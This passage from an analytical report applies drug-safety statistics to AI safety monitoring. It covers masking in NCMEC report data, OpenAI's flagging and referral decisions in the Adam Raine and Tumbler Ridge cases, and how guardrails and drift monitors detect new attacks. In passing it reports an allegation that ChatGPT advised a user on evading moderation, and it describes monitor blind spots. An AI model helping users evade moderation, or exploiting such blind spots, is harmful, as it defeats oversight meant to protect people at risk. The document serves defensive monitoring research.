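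The largest category is hard to interpret because its description keeps changing. In the committee's summary of NCMEC's letter to Grassley, these 145,000 reports concern users who "engage with or alter" a CSAM file. Two weeks later, NCMEC described the users as altering or manipulating such files. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* then counted 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made CSAM, which is the sum of the 7,000, the 30,000 and the 145,000. But someone who uploads an existing abuse image to a chatbot has engaged with the file without necessarily generating anything. Such an upload is serious in itself, but if such uploads are typical of the 145,000, the total greatly overstates how often people tried to make new images.

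In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked NCMEC for a finer breakdown, with separate figures for reports in which a member of the public mentioned a chatbot, reports based on a flagged chatbot conversation, and reports about AI-generated images. It also asked which companies had sent the reports.

NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had begun rebuilding its reporting system, partly to allow clearer categories, but that the quality of reports would still depend on what companies chose to enter. That is fair, because Amazon could have explained everything in two sentences in the form's free-text box. But a company that files hundreds of thousands of automated reports is unlikely to write explanations unless the form requires them.

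An AI company can avoid this problem in its own block log because it designs both the form and the software that fills it in. The log would need separate fields for what the safeguard detected, where the material was (in training data, an upload, a prompt or an answer) and whether a person has confirmed the detection. With those fields, anyone could have quickly separated Amazon's reports from the others.

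### How one reporter can hide or create a signal

Mixing Amazon's reports with the rest also distorts any statistic that compares one company's reports with everyone else's. Suppose an AI provider has sent 10,000 reports to a shared database, including 300 about attempts at generation. Other providers have sent 90,000 reports, including 900 about attempts. The shares are 3% and 1%, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 3.

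A new company now adds 100,000 reports. The first provider's reports stay the same, but its PRR depends on how many of the new ones are about attempts:

| New reports about attempts | Share among all other providers | First provider's PRR |
|---|---|---|
| no new company | 1.0% | 3.0 |
| 10,000 of 100,000 | 5.7% | 0.52 |
| 2,000 of 100,000 | 1.5% | 1.97 |
| 1,000 of 100,000 | 1.0% | 3.0 |
| 0 of 100,000 | 0.47% | 6.3 |

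In the second row, masking has hidden the signal, and the first provider even seems to have unusually few attempts. The PRR already falls below the usual threshold of 2 when only 2% of the new company's reports concern attempts, so masking doesn't require an extreme case.

The last row shows the opposite error. With so many unrelated reports in the comparison group, a real signal looks twice as strong, and ordinary providers start to look suspicious. The PRR of a provider with 100 attempts among its 10,000 reports would rise from 0.8 to 1.7, close to the threshold of 2.

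Amazon's reports would have caused both errors in the 2025 data. If half of a small company's AI-related reports concerned training data, its PRR would be about 17 compared with companies other than Amazon, which averaged 3%. Including Amazon raises the average to 74% and lowers the PRR to 0.67. For attempts, including Amazon raises the PRR instead. A small company that matched the other companies' average share of 7.5% would have a PRR of 3.75, because Amazon's reports lower the overall share to 2%.

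Rates per request avoid masking, because Amazon's reports to NCMEC don't change another company's number of attempts or requests. An AI company can calculate these rates to compare its own products, but NCMEC can't because it doesn't know how many requests each company handles.

### How common masking is

Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses* that significant masking is rare in large drug databases and mostly affects reactions with few reports. They examined almost 50,000 drug–reaction pairs in EudraVigilance and a Pfizer database. For each reaction, they identified the product with the largest masking effect and recalculated the statistics without it. In EudraVigilance this revealed 974 new statistical alerts, some of them for real side effects, but it hardly changed the pairs' ranking.

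The products that hid other drugs' signals the most were those already known to cause the reaction. A drug known for liver damage adds so many reports of it to the database that a weaker signal for another drug no longer stands out.

Masking is probably more common in AI data than in drug data. A drug database covers thousands of products, and even a heavily reported one accounts for only a small share of the reports. In a Chinese database, the antibiotic levofloxacin had the most reports of any drug, with about 6% of the total. By contrast, Amazon sent about 73% of the AI-related child-safety reports in 2025. A company's block log may be just as lopsided if most of its users are on one product, or if one classifier is much stricter than the others.

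### Removing outliers and splitting the data

The simplest remedy is to leave out the dominant source and calculate again. In the invented example, this restores the PRR of 3. This remedy works well when one source is obviously different, as Amazon's scans were, but it is harder to justify when the dominant source contains ordinary data. The analyst then has to decide what to remove, and could choose the exclusion that produces the most interesting result.

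Vaccines account for many of the safety reports in children's medicine, so they can hide signals for other medicines. *Masking by vaccines in pediatric drug safety signal detection* (2018) found that removing vaccine reports changes the results for other medicines, and that the size of the change depends on how often people report the same reaction after a vaccine. The study recommends analysing age groups separately and removing vaccine reports when the reaction is one that people typically report after vaccination at that age. For AI, the equivalent would be to leave out reports from training-data scans when looking for attempts by users, but to keep them when comparing how companies clean their data.

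Another remedy is *stratification*, which means splitting the data into groups and comparing only within each group. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *A stratification method based on clustering for the minimization of data masking*, tried this on 1.08 million records from the Chinese database. They divided the data into 21 groups so that rarely reported drugs and reactions were no longer compared with very common ones, and calculated the information component within each group. They then checked the alerts against the side effects listed on drug labels:

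| | Without splitting | With splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 6,853 | 10,336 |
| Known side effects among them | 3,739 | 5,046 |
| Share of known side effects found | 29.9% | 40.4% |
| Share of alerts that were known side effects | 54.6% | 48.8% |

Splitting found 1,656 known side effects that the ordinary analysis had missed, but it also missed 349 that the ordinary analysis had found. Wei and colleagues therefore advise using it alongside the ordinary method. Their test may also overstate how much masking there was, since they treated every known side effect that raised no alert as masked, and some of these may have had too few reports to raise one.

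They mention regression as a third option. It analyses each report individually and estimates the effects of all the drugs at once, so no data need to be removed. In earlier work it found some signals sooner than the information component did, but the calculations are slow.

Splitting AI reports by origin seems more useful than splitting them by frequency. Training-data scans, user uploads, prompts, and public complaints would each form a group. An analyst would compare a company's prompt reports only with other companies' prompt reports, so a million reports from training data could no longer affect the result. Each report would have to include its origin, which the checkbox did not capture.

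Repeating the analysis with a different comparison group also helps. Qin and Chen (2026), in *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, compared each drug first with other drugs for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and then with all medicines given to children. Methylphenidate, which accounted for 51% of the reports, had no strong signals in either comparison, so this result did not depend on the comparison group.

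### When several reports describe one event

Duplicate reports distort the statistics differently. If the provider with a PRR of 3 accidentally sends every report twice, the PRR stays the same and only its confidence interval is wrong, as with the users who retried blocked requests. But if it sends only the 300 reports about attempts twice, they make up 600 of 10,300 reports, and the PRR rises to 5.8.

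Such errors are common in child-safety reporting. Meta (2026) acknowledged sending a temporary wave of duplicate and near-duplicate reports in mid-2025 after it expanded its scanning of Instagram. The dating app Grindr resubmitted about 7,000 reports to add missing locations. Like xAI's, these resubmissions made the reports more useful to the police, but they could inflate the total if the database counts each new version as a new case.

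Drug regulators have a routine for different versions of a case. As Qin and Chen describe, researchers who use the American database follow three steps:

1. For each case number, keep only the most recent version.
2. If two versions have the same date, keep the one with the higher record number.
3. Delete every case on the regulator's lists of withdrawn reports.

The third step would have helped with Amazon's reports. Amazon retracted more than a million of them, but the total of 1.5 million in NCMEC's annual report still includes the retracted reports. The steps do miss some duplicates. If a doctor and a patient report the same reaction separately, the two reports have different case numbers and both remain.

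It can also be unclear what counts as a duplicate. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos in 2025, but only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were unique. If 1,000 people share the same picture, someone estimating the number of offenders should count every upload, while someone looking for children who are newly in danger should count the picture once. Similarly, if 1,000 users copy a prompt that gets around a safeguard, a block log may contain 1,000 attempts at misuse but only one new method.

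A company can also create a false trend by changing how it counts. Meta now groups copies of viral images into a single report, which it says contributed significantly to the fall in CyberTipline reports in 2024. Someone who didn't know this could conclude that there was less abuse.

### When the law changes the count

In May 2024 a new US law, the REPORT Act, began requiring online companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement as well as CSAM. Trafficking reports had previously been voluntary. Companies sent 8,480 of them in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, more than twelve times as many. NCMEC puts the increase from 2024 to 2025 at 323%, which implies about 25,000 reports in 2024, when the law applied for only part of the year.

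Shehan sees the increase as a more realistic picture of a crime that companies had seldom reported, and the timing supports this. If trafficking had stayed at the same level, the companies' voluntary reports in 2023 would have covered at most 8% of the cases they now report. That would be similar to the share of side effects that doctors report, which was about 6% in the median study.

But NCMEC found problems in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports on enticement and trafficking, and police could not pursue many of them. A company that risks a penalty for not reporting has a reason to report doubtful cases too. The twelvefold increase therefore probably includes both real cases that companies used to withhold and weak ones they would once have ignored, and the totals don't show how many there are of each.

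Errors in routing reports can also change the numbers. In September 2025 Meta and NCMEC introduced a separate category for less urgent reports, which were not supposed to go straight to the police units that investigate crimes against children. According to Meta, a coding error at NCMEC sent them there anyway until Meta discovered it in January 2026. Correcting the error reduced the number of non-CSAM reports reaching these units by about 45%. A police unit tracking its incoming cases would have seen a sudden drop that did not reflect any reduction in harm to children.

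To separate the effect of a law from a change in the crime, an analyst could look at reports the law doesn't cover. Members of the public, who have no duty to report, sent about 170,000 reports to the CyberTipline in 2025. About 23% of the companies registered with NCMEC are based outside the United States and also report voluntarily. If trafficking reports from these sources had risen sharply since 2023, more trafficking would be a plausible explanation, but if they had stayed level, the law would probably explain most of the overall increase. Publicity about the law may also encourage voluntary reports, so the comparison is imperfect. Regulators will need a similar comparison if they start to require incident reports from AI companies, because the number of reports is likely to jump in the first year whether or not AI has become more dangerous.

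## Adam Raine and Tumbler Ridge: what happens after a person is flagged

A company can't use statistics on thousands of blocks or reports to decide what to do about one person whose messages keep setting off its safeguards. Two cases involving ChatGPT show how difficult that decision is. In the first, a teenager died by suicide after months of flagged messages. In the second, OpenAI banned a user who killed eight people about eight months later. Both cases led to lawsuits that have not reached trial, so much of the public information is one side's account.

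### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint*, by Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and flagged 377 of them for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April.

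The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him, although ChatGPT did refuse to make an image of a famous person because the request broke its content policy. If so, a log of blocks alone might include the refused image request but none of the 377 flags.

In its response to the court, OpenAI denied causing Raine's death and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A block log might not include these replies either, since a reply that recommends a helpline and then continues the conversation is not a block. The two sides' figures are compatible, because a model can recommend help a hundred times while a classifier keeps flagging the conversation and no person steps in.

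More flags would probably not have led OpenAI to call the police. Its *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, explains that the company might report an imminent threat to other people but did not refer self-harm cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy. OpenAI has since introduced parental controls, and it may notify a parent if its system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to the parent's.

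The Raine case is now part of a larger proceeding. In February, Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a judge had coordinated 13 lawsuits. By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The court approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August, so the litigation could last for years.

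### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged an account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence. Human reviewers then had to decide whether to ban the account and whether to tell the police. They banned it but did not find "credible and imminent planning", as O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government. British Columbia alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

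On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in the province, and then took her own life. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered she had used a second account, which its system for recognising banned users had missed.

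In the letter, sent 16 days after the attack, O'Leary made four commitments:

- to keep strengthening the criteria for referring users to the police
- to set up direct contacts with Canadian police
- to direct users in distress to help in their own region
- to get better at detecting banned users who return, and to reassess the thresholds of its automated systems periodically

OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria several months before the letter, so that a user no longer had to mention the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account it banned in June. If the change came before the attack, as the letter suggests, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned under the old ones. Any company that lowers its referral threshold should recheck previously banned accounts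 whose text it still has.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), trained staff review a flagged exchange alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to judge the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

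### What a series of flags adds

A single score can be badly wrong. The complaint alleges that the last photograph Raine uploaded, hours before he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk, although it was directly related to his plans. A classifier given only one photograph can easily make such a mistake, but someone who had read the previous months of conversation probably would not.

The rise in weekly flags is also strong evidence. If Raine's flags had kept arriving at random at an average of 2.5 a week, the probability of 20 or more in a given week would have been far below one in a billion. The true probability would be higher because messages from one person are not independent, but chance alone is still a very poor explanation.

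An analyst who divided the number of flags by the number of messages could still miss the increase. The complaint alleges that Raine's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If "a few dozen" means 35 and each chat counts as one message, about 1% of his messages set off a flag both at the start (2.5 of 245 a week) and at the end (20 of 2,100). Rates worked for the invoice feature because they allowed a fair comparison between products of different sizes. But asking more homework questions doesn't make a suicidal teenager safer, so for one person the count matters at least as much as the rate.

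Factories have long used a method that detects this kind of gradual increase early, the *cumulative sum chart*. Suppose a user normally has two or three flags a week. Each week, the system subtracts 4 from the number of flags and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever it becomes negative. It alerts a reviewer when the total passes 10. For an invented user, this might look as follows:

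| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

The alert comes in week 8, when the user has nine flags. A rule that required 20 flags in one week would not have triggered an alert by then.

Among millions of users, such a system would also raise alerts about novelists, nursing students and volunteers training for a crisis line. A person should therefore read the conversations behind each alert, which requires staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages. With so few reviewers, a series of flags may be most useful for deciding whose conversations to read first.

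Context can also help the model respond more safely. The Raines argue in their lawsuit that OpenAI tested its models' safety almost entirely on isolated prompts, while designing the product for long conversations (Hendrix, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2025). In May 2026, OpenAI introduced *safety summaries*, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in tests spanning several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

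These results are encouraging but hard to interpret without the starting levels, since a 50% improvement could mean going from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The tests used deliberately difficult scenarios, not real users. The summaries also scored lower for factual accuracy (4.34 out of 5) than for relevance (4.93), and an error in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations.

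A series of messages is useful only if the company can tell that they come from the same person. OpenAI ended the series when it banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account for breaking its rules. It did not connect her second account with the first, so she would have looked like a new user.

OpenAI now counts more than 1,800 refusals across her conversations with ChatGPT, and over 500 replies urging her to get professional help, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The company cites these numbers in its defence, and each refusal may well have been correct. But 1,800 refusals to one person are also a warning sign, even if many were retries. The published figures don't separate the two accounts, so it is unclear how many refusals came after the ban.

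### Judging one case at a time

A statistical scan like those used on drug reports would have missed both cases. If ChatGPT's users set off a million self-harm flags in a week, 20 flags from one teenager would be 0.002% of the total. One account banned for violent content would be just as hard to spot among all the others.

For this reason drug regulators do not rely on statistics alone. As the British example showed, a person reviews reports of deaths and of reactions in children whatever the ratio. Reviewers also judge how likely it is that the drug caused the reaction in a particular patient. Many use a scale from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, known as the *WHO-UMC scale*:

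| Grade | Main conditions, simplified |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, no disease or other drug explains the reaction, and the patient's response to stopping the drug fits too. The reaction is a specific, recognised one, and if necessary a second exposure confirms the link |
| Probable | The timing fits, other explanations are unlikely, and the patient responds as expected when the drug is stopped |
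| Possible | The timing fits, but a disease or another drug could also explain the reaction |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and there are other plausible explanations |
| Conditional | The reviewer needs more data, which may still arrive |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can complete it |

The scale would probably rate ChatGPT's contribution to Raine's death as "possible". The timing fits, because he was using ChatGPT heavily until hours before he died. But the complaint itself quotes him saying he had been suicidal for years, which is another possible explanation. And because he died, nobody can know whether he would have recovered if he had stopped using it.

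A grade of "possible" does not rule out causation. One possible case proves little, but regulators take a series of similar cases seriously, and doctors learned of the link between rifabutin and uveitis mainly from such a series. The coordinated lawsuits could become one if independent reviewers graded each case by the same rules. However, the cases are not a fair sample, because lawyers choose strong ones and publicity brings in more.

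The Tumbler Ridge case would be "conditional" for now. Bot Mutiny cites a report in *Mother Jones* magazine that ChatGPT advised the attacker on avoiding OpenAI's moderation. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and says the attacker's use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90% after she complained about its newer versions, which would weaken the link in time between her use and the attack. Outsiders need the full conversations to judge between these accounts. In September, British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). On 3 December a judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep all the quoted conversations secret, but the parties are still negotiating over the complete logs.

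The WHO-UMC scale covers only whether the product caused the harm. A company also needs to determine whether its records contained a warning that it could have acted on. In the Tumbler Ridge case, they clearly did, even if ChatGPT contributed nothing to the attack.

A doctor can rarely give a patient a suspected drug again to see whether the reaction returns, because that could be dangerous. But an AI company can replay a stored conversation up to a critical point a hundred times, with and without a particular safeguard, and count how often the model gives a harmful answer. This would show whether the original answer was a fluke or a regular failure, though not what the person would have done after a better answer.

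### The missing outcome

To test a threshold for intervention, a company needs to know what happened to the people on either side of it, but it rarely finds out. For example, the attacker's use of ChatGPT dropped by 90%. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had given her a series of *safe completions*, replies that leave out the dangerous part of an answer. She then wrote that she disliked the new versions and would use another company's AI.

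The user who carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack had become much less active in OpenAI's records a few months earlier. In those records, the drop could look like a success for the safeguards. She may have found what she wanted elsewhere, or her plans may have depended very little on AI. We can't tell which from OpenAI's logs.

Calling the police makes the outcome even harder to interpret:

| | Would otherwise have attacked | Would never have attacked |
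|---|---|---|
| Company tells the police | The police may prevent the attack, so nothing happens | Nothing happens, apart from the effects of the investigation |
| Company only bans the user | There is an attack, and the company may hear of it in the news | Nothing happens |

In three of the four cells, the company may see no attack, so a referral that saved lives can look exactly like a false alarm. The company learns that it missed an attacker only if news reports give a name it can match to an account.

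Attacks are so rare that waiting for more data does not help much. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 accounts a year that fall just short of its threshold, and one in 10,000 of their users goes on to attack someone. The company would expect one attack in ten years, far too few to show whether the threshold should be higher or lower.

The company can learn more from outcomes that are less extreme but more common. Police could tell it whether they found a weapon, a history of threats or a misunderstanding. Two reviewers could judge the same case separately, which would at least show how consistent the decisions are. After an attack, the company could compare the attacker's record with the records of a few hundred randomly chosen users whom it banned for similar content. A better rule might have caught the attacker if that record stands out, but if most of the records look the same, a rule that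 caught the attacker would also have caught hundreds of harmless people.

### Whether to tell the police more often

The strongest reason for wider referral is that a company may have information nobody else has, and a flag too weak for it to act on alone could be decisive when combined with what the police know. Suppose a certain pattern of messages is 100 times as common among people planning an attack as among other users. If one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, the chance that a person with this pattern is planning one is only about 0.1%. But suppose the police already know that this person has made threats and has access to a gun, and that one in 500 such people goes on to attack. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, the messages raise the chance from 0.2% to about 17%.

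A mistaken police visit is also usually much less serious than a mass shooting. OpenAI has partly accepted this argument. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised for not alerting the police to the banned account, and the company now applies the looser criteria.

OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The service has hundreds of millions of users, so this is about one referral per million users or fewer. At that pace, the new rule leads to roughly 800 referrals a year. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no number of arrests or charges. The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but readers can't confirm this from the published number.

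OpenAI linked to two news reports to support that claim. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His detention therefore began around 20 June, so this referral can't have been one of the 200.

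If the accusation against him is true, the referral may have saved a child's life, but if it is false, he lost almost two months of freedom because of what he typed to a chatbot. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. A referral should include both, because a violent sentence can mean something different if the model had just proposed writing a crime story.

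The main argument against wider referral is the risk of false accusations. As with Fable 5's classifiers, most alarms about rare events are false, and each false referral could bring armed police to someone's home, which is especially risky for people in a mental health crisis. Many weak reports could also distract police from urgent ones.

Privacy is another objection. People tell ChatGPT things they have told nobody else. Al-Sibai reported that many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scanned conversations and might refer some to the police.

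People who fear a police visit may also stop writing about violent or suicidal thoughts. They would lose any encouragement to seek help that they were getting, and the company would no longer see the warning signs. No one knows how often this happens, and it is hard to measure because the same data on outcomes are missing. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's complaint about the safer versions of ChatGPT suggests that some users will leave over much less than a police referral.

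OpenAI's looser criteria seem justified, because someone planning an attack has little reason to tell a chatbot the target, means and timing. Requiring companies to report every conversation flagged for violence would go too far. It would make more sense for trained staff to read many more flagged conversations and refer only the most worrying ones to the police, on the condition that the police report back on what they found.

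The courts may decide how much of this is voluntary. In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' lawsuits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia sued a few days later. The unredacted text of a motion to dismiss became public on 7 December, weeks after OpenAI had filed it (IT之家, 2026, *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*, a Chinese news report). In the motion, OpenAI argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person.

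The comparison with a therapist is imperfect. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge a threat, while OpenAI may have only text from someone it can't identify. But few therapists have a word-for-word record of everything a patient has told them, or have refused that patient's requests 1,800 times.

OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026, but the company has not committed to including referral numbers by country or the number of accounts it bans.

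## Guardrails in company products and alerts in hospitals: detecting new attacks and model failures

OpenAI's systems flagged Adam Raine and the Tumbler Ridge attacker because their messages resembled material that OpenAI had trained its classifiers to recognise. A new kind of misuse may not resemble any of that material, in which case the first warning has to come from another source.

### What Sangfor's guardrail let through

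Sangfor, a technology company in Shenzhen, sells a *guardrail*, a safety classifier that customers such as banks put around their AI models. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes how the company keeps it up to date. From April to June 2026, 15 new threats required an update. An automated system resolved 14 of them by generating examples of the threat and retraining the classifier. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and Sangfor's security staff took over.

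Each round of updates began with something the version then in use had let through, so a log of blocks alone would have been a poor place to look for new disguises or subjects. Staff learned about new ways to disguise harmful requests through their own test attacks, customers, research papers and security forums. They learned about new harmful subjects mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling getting past the guardrail.

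It would still have been of some use, because new threats rarely get through every time. The table below takes the error rates that Ming and colleagues measured for two of the threats and applies them to an invented week with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests of each kind.

| | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Total blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling, old version | 426 | 178 | 604 |
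| Gambling, updated version | 989 | 15 | 1,004 |
| New disguise, old version | 974 | 669 | 1,643 |
| New disguise, updated version | 977 | 17 | 994 |

The old version misses 574 harmful requests about gambling. Blocks rise by two-thirds after the update, so the problem seems to grow just when the company has dealt with it. The new disguise does give an early warning, because blocks rise before the update: the old version blocks most requests written in the unfamiliar form, including harmless ones. A sudden rise in blocks of odd-looking text may therefore be a good reason to look for a new technique, but a new subject in ordinary language is much easier to miss. Two threats are too few to show how often either pattern occurs.

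Sangfor also searches its traffic for unfamiliar subjects. Much as in Clio, a model turns each conversation into numbers, and the system calculates its average distance from the ten most similar training examples. It sets aside conversations whose distance exceeds that of 99% of the training examples. This rule would set aside about 1% of ordinary traffic, or 10,000 conversations in a million, so staff review only clusters of at least 30 similar conversations. The search needs the text of conversations that the guardrail allowed, which a block log doesn't contain. A rival system that looked for text with an unusual form never flagged two new kinds of misinformation, because they read like normal messages.

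An update now takes 16 to 24 hours, down from 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. These times measure how fast Sangfor responds once it has evidence of a threat, not how long the threat went unnoticed. The count of new threats also depends on the company's capacity. Staff used to handle at most three or four a month, so the rise to 15 in about two months could have happened without any increase in attacks.

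### Why a block rate is not an error rate

Uber's guardrail for its customer-facing AI agents uses a description of each agent's job. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of writing that description. With a list of forbidden requests, the guardrail blocked 87% of attacks in a set of test messages, but only 15% of other requests that fell outside the agent's job. A refined list of permitted requests raised these figures to 97% and 94%.

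A list of permitted uses can block things that nobody thought to forbid, so its log is more likely to contain a new problem. But the log will also contain many harmless requests, such as asking a travel assistant for a poem, and someone has to separate these from the attacks.

Pal and colleagues use block rates to choose cases to investigate, not as error rates. Their system, for example, rejects 2.1% of production traffic because the text is too long, but wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate requests. If the system logged both kinds of rejection together, a new feature that encouraged long messages could look like a wave of attacks.

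Before a new policy takes effect, Uber tests it in a shadow deployment on a sample of traffic, and staff examine the cases where its decisions differ from the current policy's. This finds borderline cases efficiently, but a difference doesn't show which policy is right, and both can be wrong when they agree. To measure errors, Uber gives the conversation and the agent's job description to a stronger AI judge without revealing the guardrail's decision. An independent review then settles the cases where the judge and guardrail disagree, and also checks a sample where they agree to find mistakes they share. Uber reports that in production its guardrail wrongly allows fewer than 2% of the requests it should block.

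### What happens when someone checks every week

An early-warning system has to test the data repeatedly, and every test is another chance of a false alarm. If a company tests each week's blocks separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* weeks is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 19% after four weeks and 93% after a year. Testing the running total lowers this chance because successive totals consist mostly of the same blocks, but with a standard 5% test it still reaches about 32% after 50 tests.

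Vaccine researchers have the same difficulty, since they want to check a new vaccine every week and not wait a year for one final test. They use *sequential tests*, which allow for repeated looks. One of these is the *maximised sequential probability ratio test* (MaxSPRT). At each look it compares two explanations: that nothing has changed, and that events have become more frequent by whatever factor fits the data best. If *c* events have occurred and μ were expected, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

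LLR = c × ln(c ÷ μ) − (c − μ)

when *c* is larger than μ, and zero otherwise. An alarm follows when the LLR passes a limit that the researchers set in advance, so that the chance of any false alarm during the whole period is 5%. For a period with 50 expected events, the limit is about 3.82.

Suppose a company expects one block a week in a rare but serious category and plans to watch it for 50 weeks. An alarm then requires the following totals:

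| Week | Expected blocks | Ordinary one-sided 5% test | MaxSPRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 63 | 71 |

Because the company checks every week, the limit in week 10 is 20 blocks instead of 16. If the true rate is double the expected one from the start, the average total reaches the limit after about ten weeks. If the rate doubles only after 20 normal weeks, the average total takes another 19 weeks to reach the limit, because the normal weeks dilute the increase. The cumulative sum chart described earlier for one user's flags avoids this problem because its total returns to zero in quiet periods. MaxSPRT therefore suits the months after a launch, and a cumulative sum is probably better for a product that has been running for years.

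### Comparing today's traffic with a reference

Better methods of counting blocks still miss the harm that isn't blocked. A *drift monitor* compares recent traffic with a reference period in which staff believe nothing was wrong. It can compare what users write, classifier scores, or how often the classifier is likely to be wrong.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, built a monitor of the last kind. It reads a safety classifier's internal activity and estimates the chance that each decision is wrong. A cumulative sum test, run separately on allowed and blocked conversations, raises an alarm if doubtful decisions become more common. An increase in doubtful "safe" decisions suggests that the classifier is missing harm, even if the number of blocks stays the same.

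They tested it by slowly mixing a new category of harm into recorded conversations until it made up 30% of the traffic. They also ran it and two existing kinds of monitor on 90 streams with no new category. All three had the same nominal limit, which allowed false alarms in up to 30% of runs.

| What the monitor compares | Detected | Median share of new category at the alarm | False alarms in 90 runs |
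|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of a wrong decision | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 |
| Spread of the classifier's scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 |
| Share of low-confidence decisions | not meaningful | not meaningful | 90 |

The third monitor failed because low-confidence decisions made up 6.1% of the traffic used to set it up and 7.3% of later ordinary traffic. The difference was real but unrelated to harm. Sequential testing can't correct for a reference that differs from normal traffic.

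A company with few reviewers might well prefer the second monitor, which was slightly slower but had no false alarms. Neither successful monitor was fast. When the new category reached 11.5% of traffic, about 420 of its conversations had already arrived. Few new kinds of misuse will make up a tenth of a large chatbot's traffic, so a company would have to monitor much smaller groups, such as one product or one customer.

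Updating the reference can also hide a problem. In another experiment, Sandoval and Topcu introduced new attack categories one after another, adding each to the reference once they had repaired the system. In two of five series, a later category caused no alarm. By then, earlier attack categories made up 43% and 54% of the reference in those two series. A company that recalculates its baseline every month could gradually include an attack in it.

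### When the model changes and the guardrail does not

Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters deliberately, but a guardrail's behaviour can also change without anyone modifying it. Guardrails that monitor a model's internal activity, as Anthropic's second-generation classifiers do, can be affected if the model is updated but the guardrails are not.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set guardrails of this kind to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model and remeasured without changing the guardrail. The share of harmless prompts that were flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

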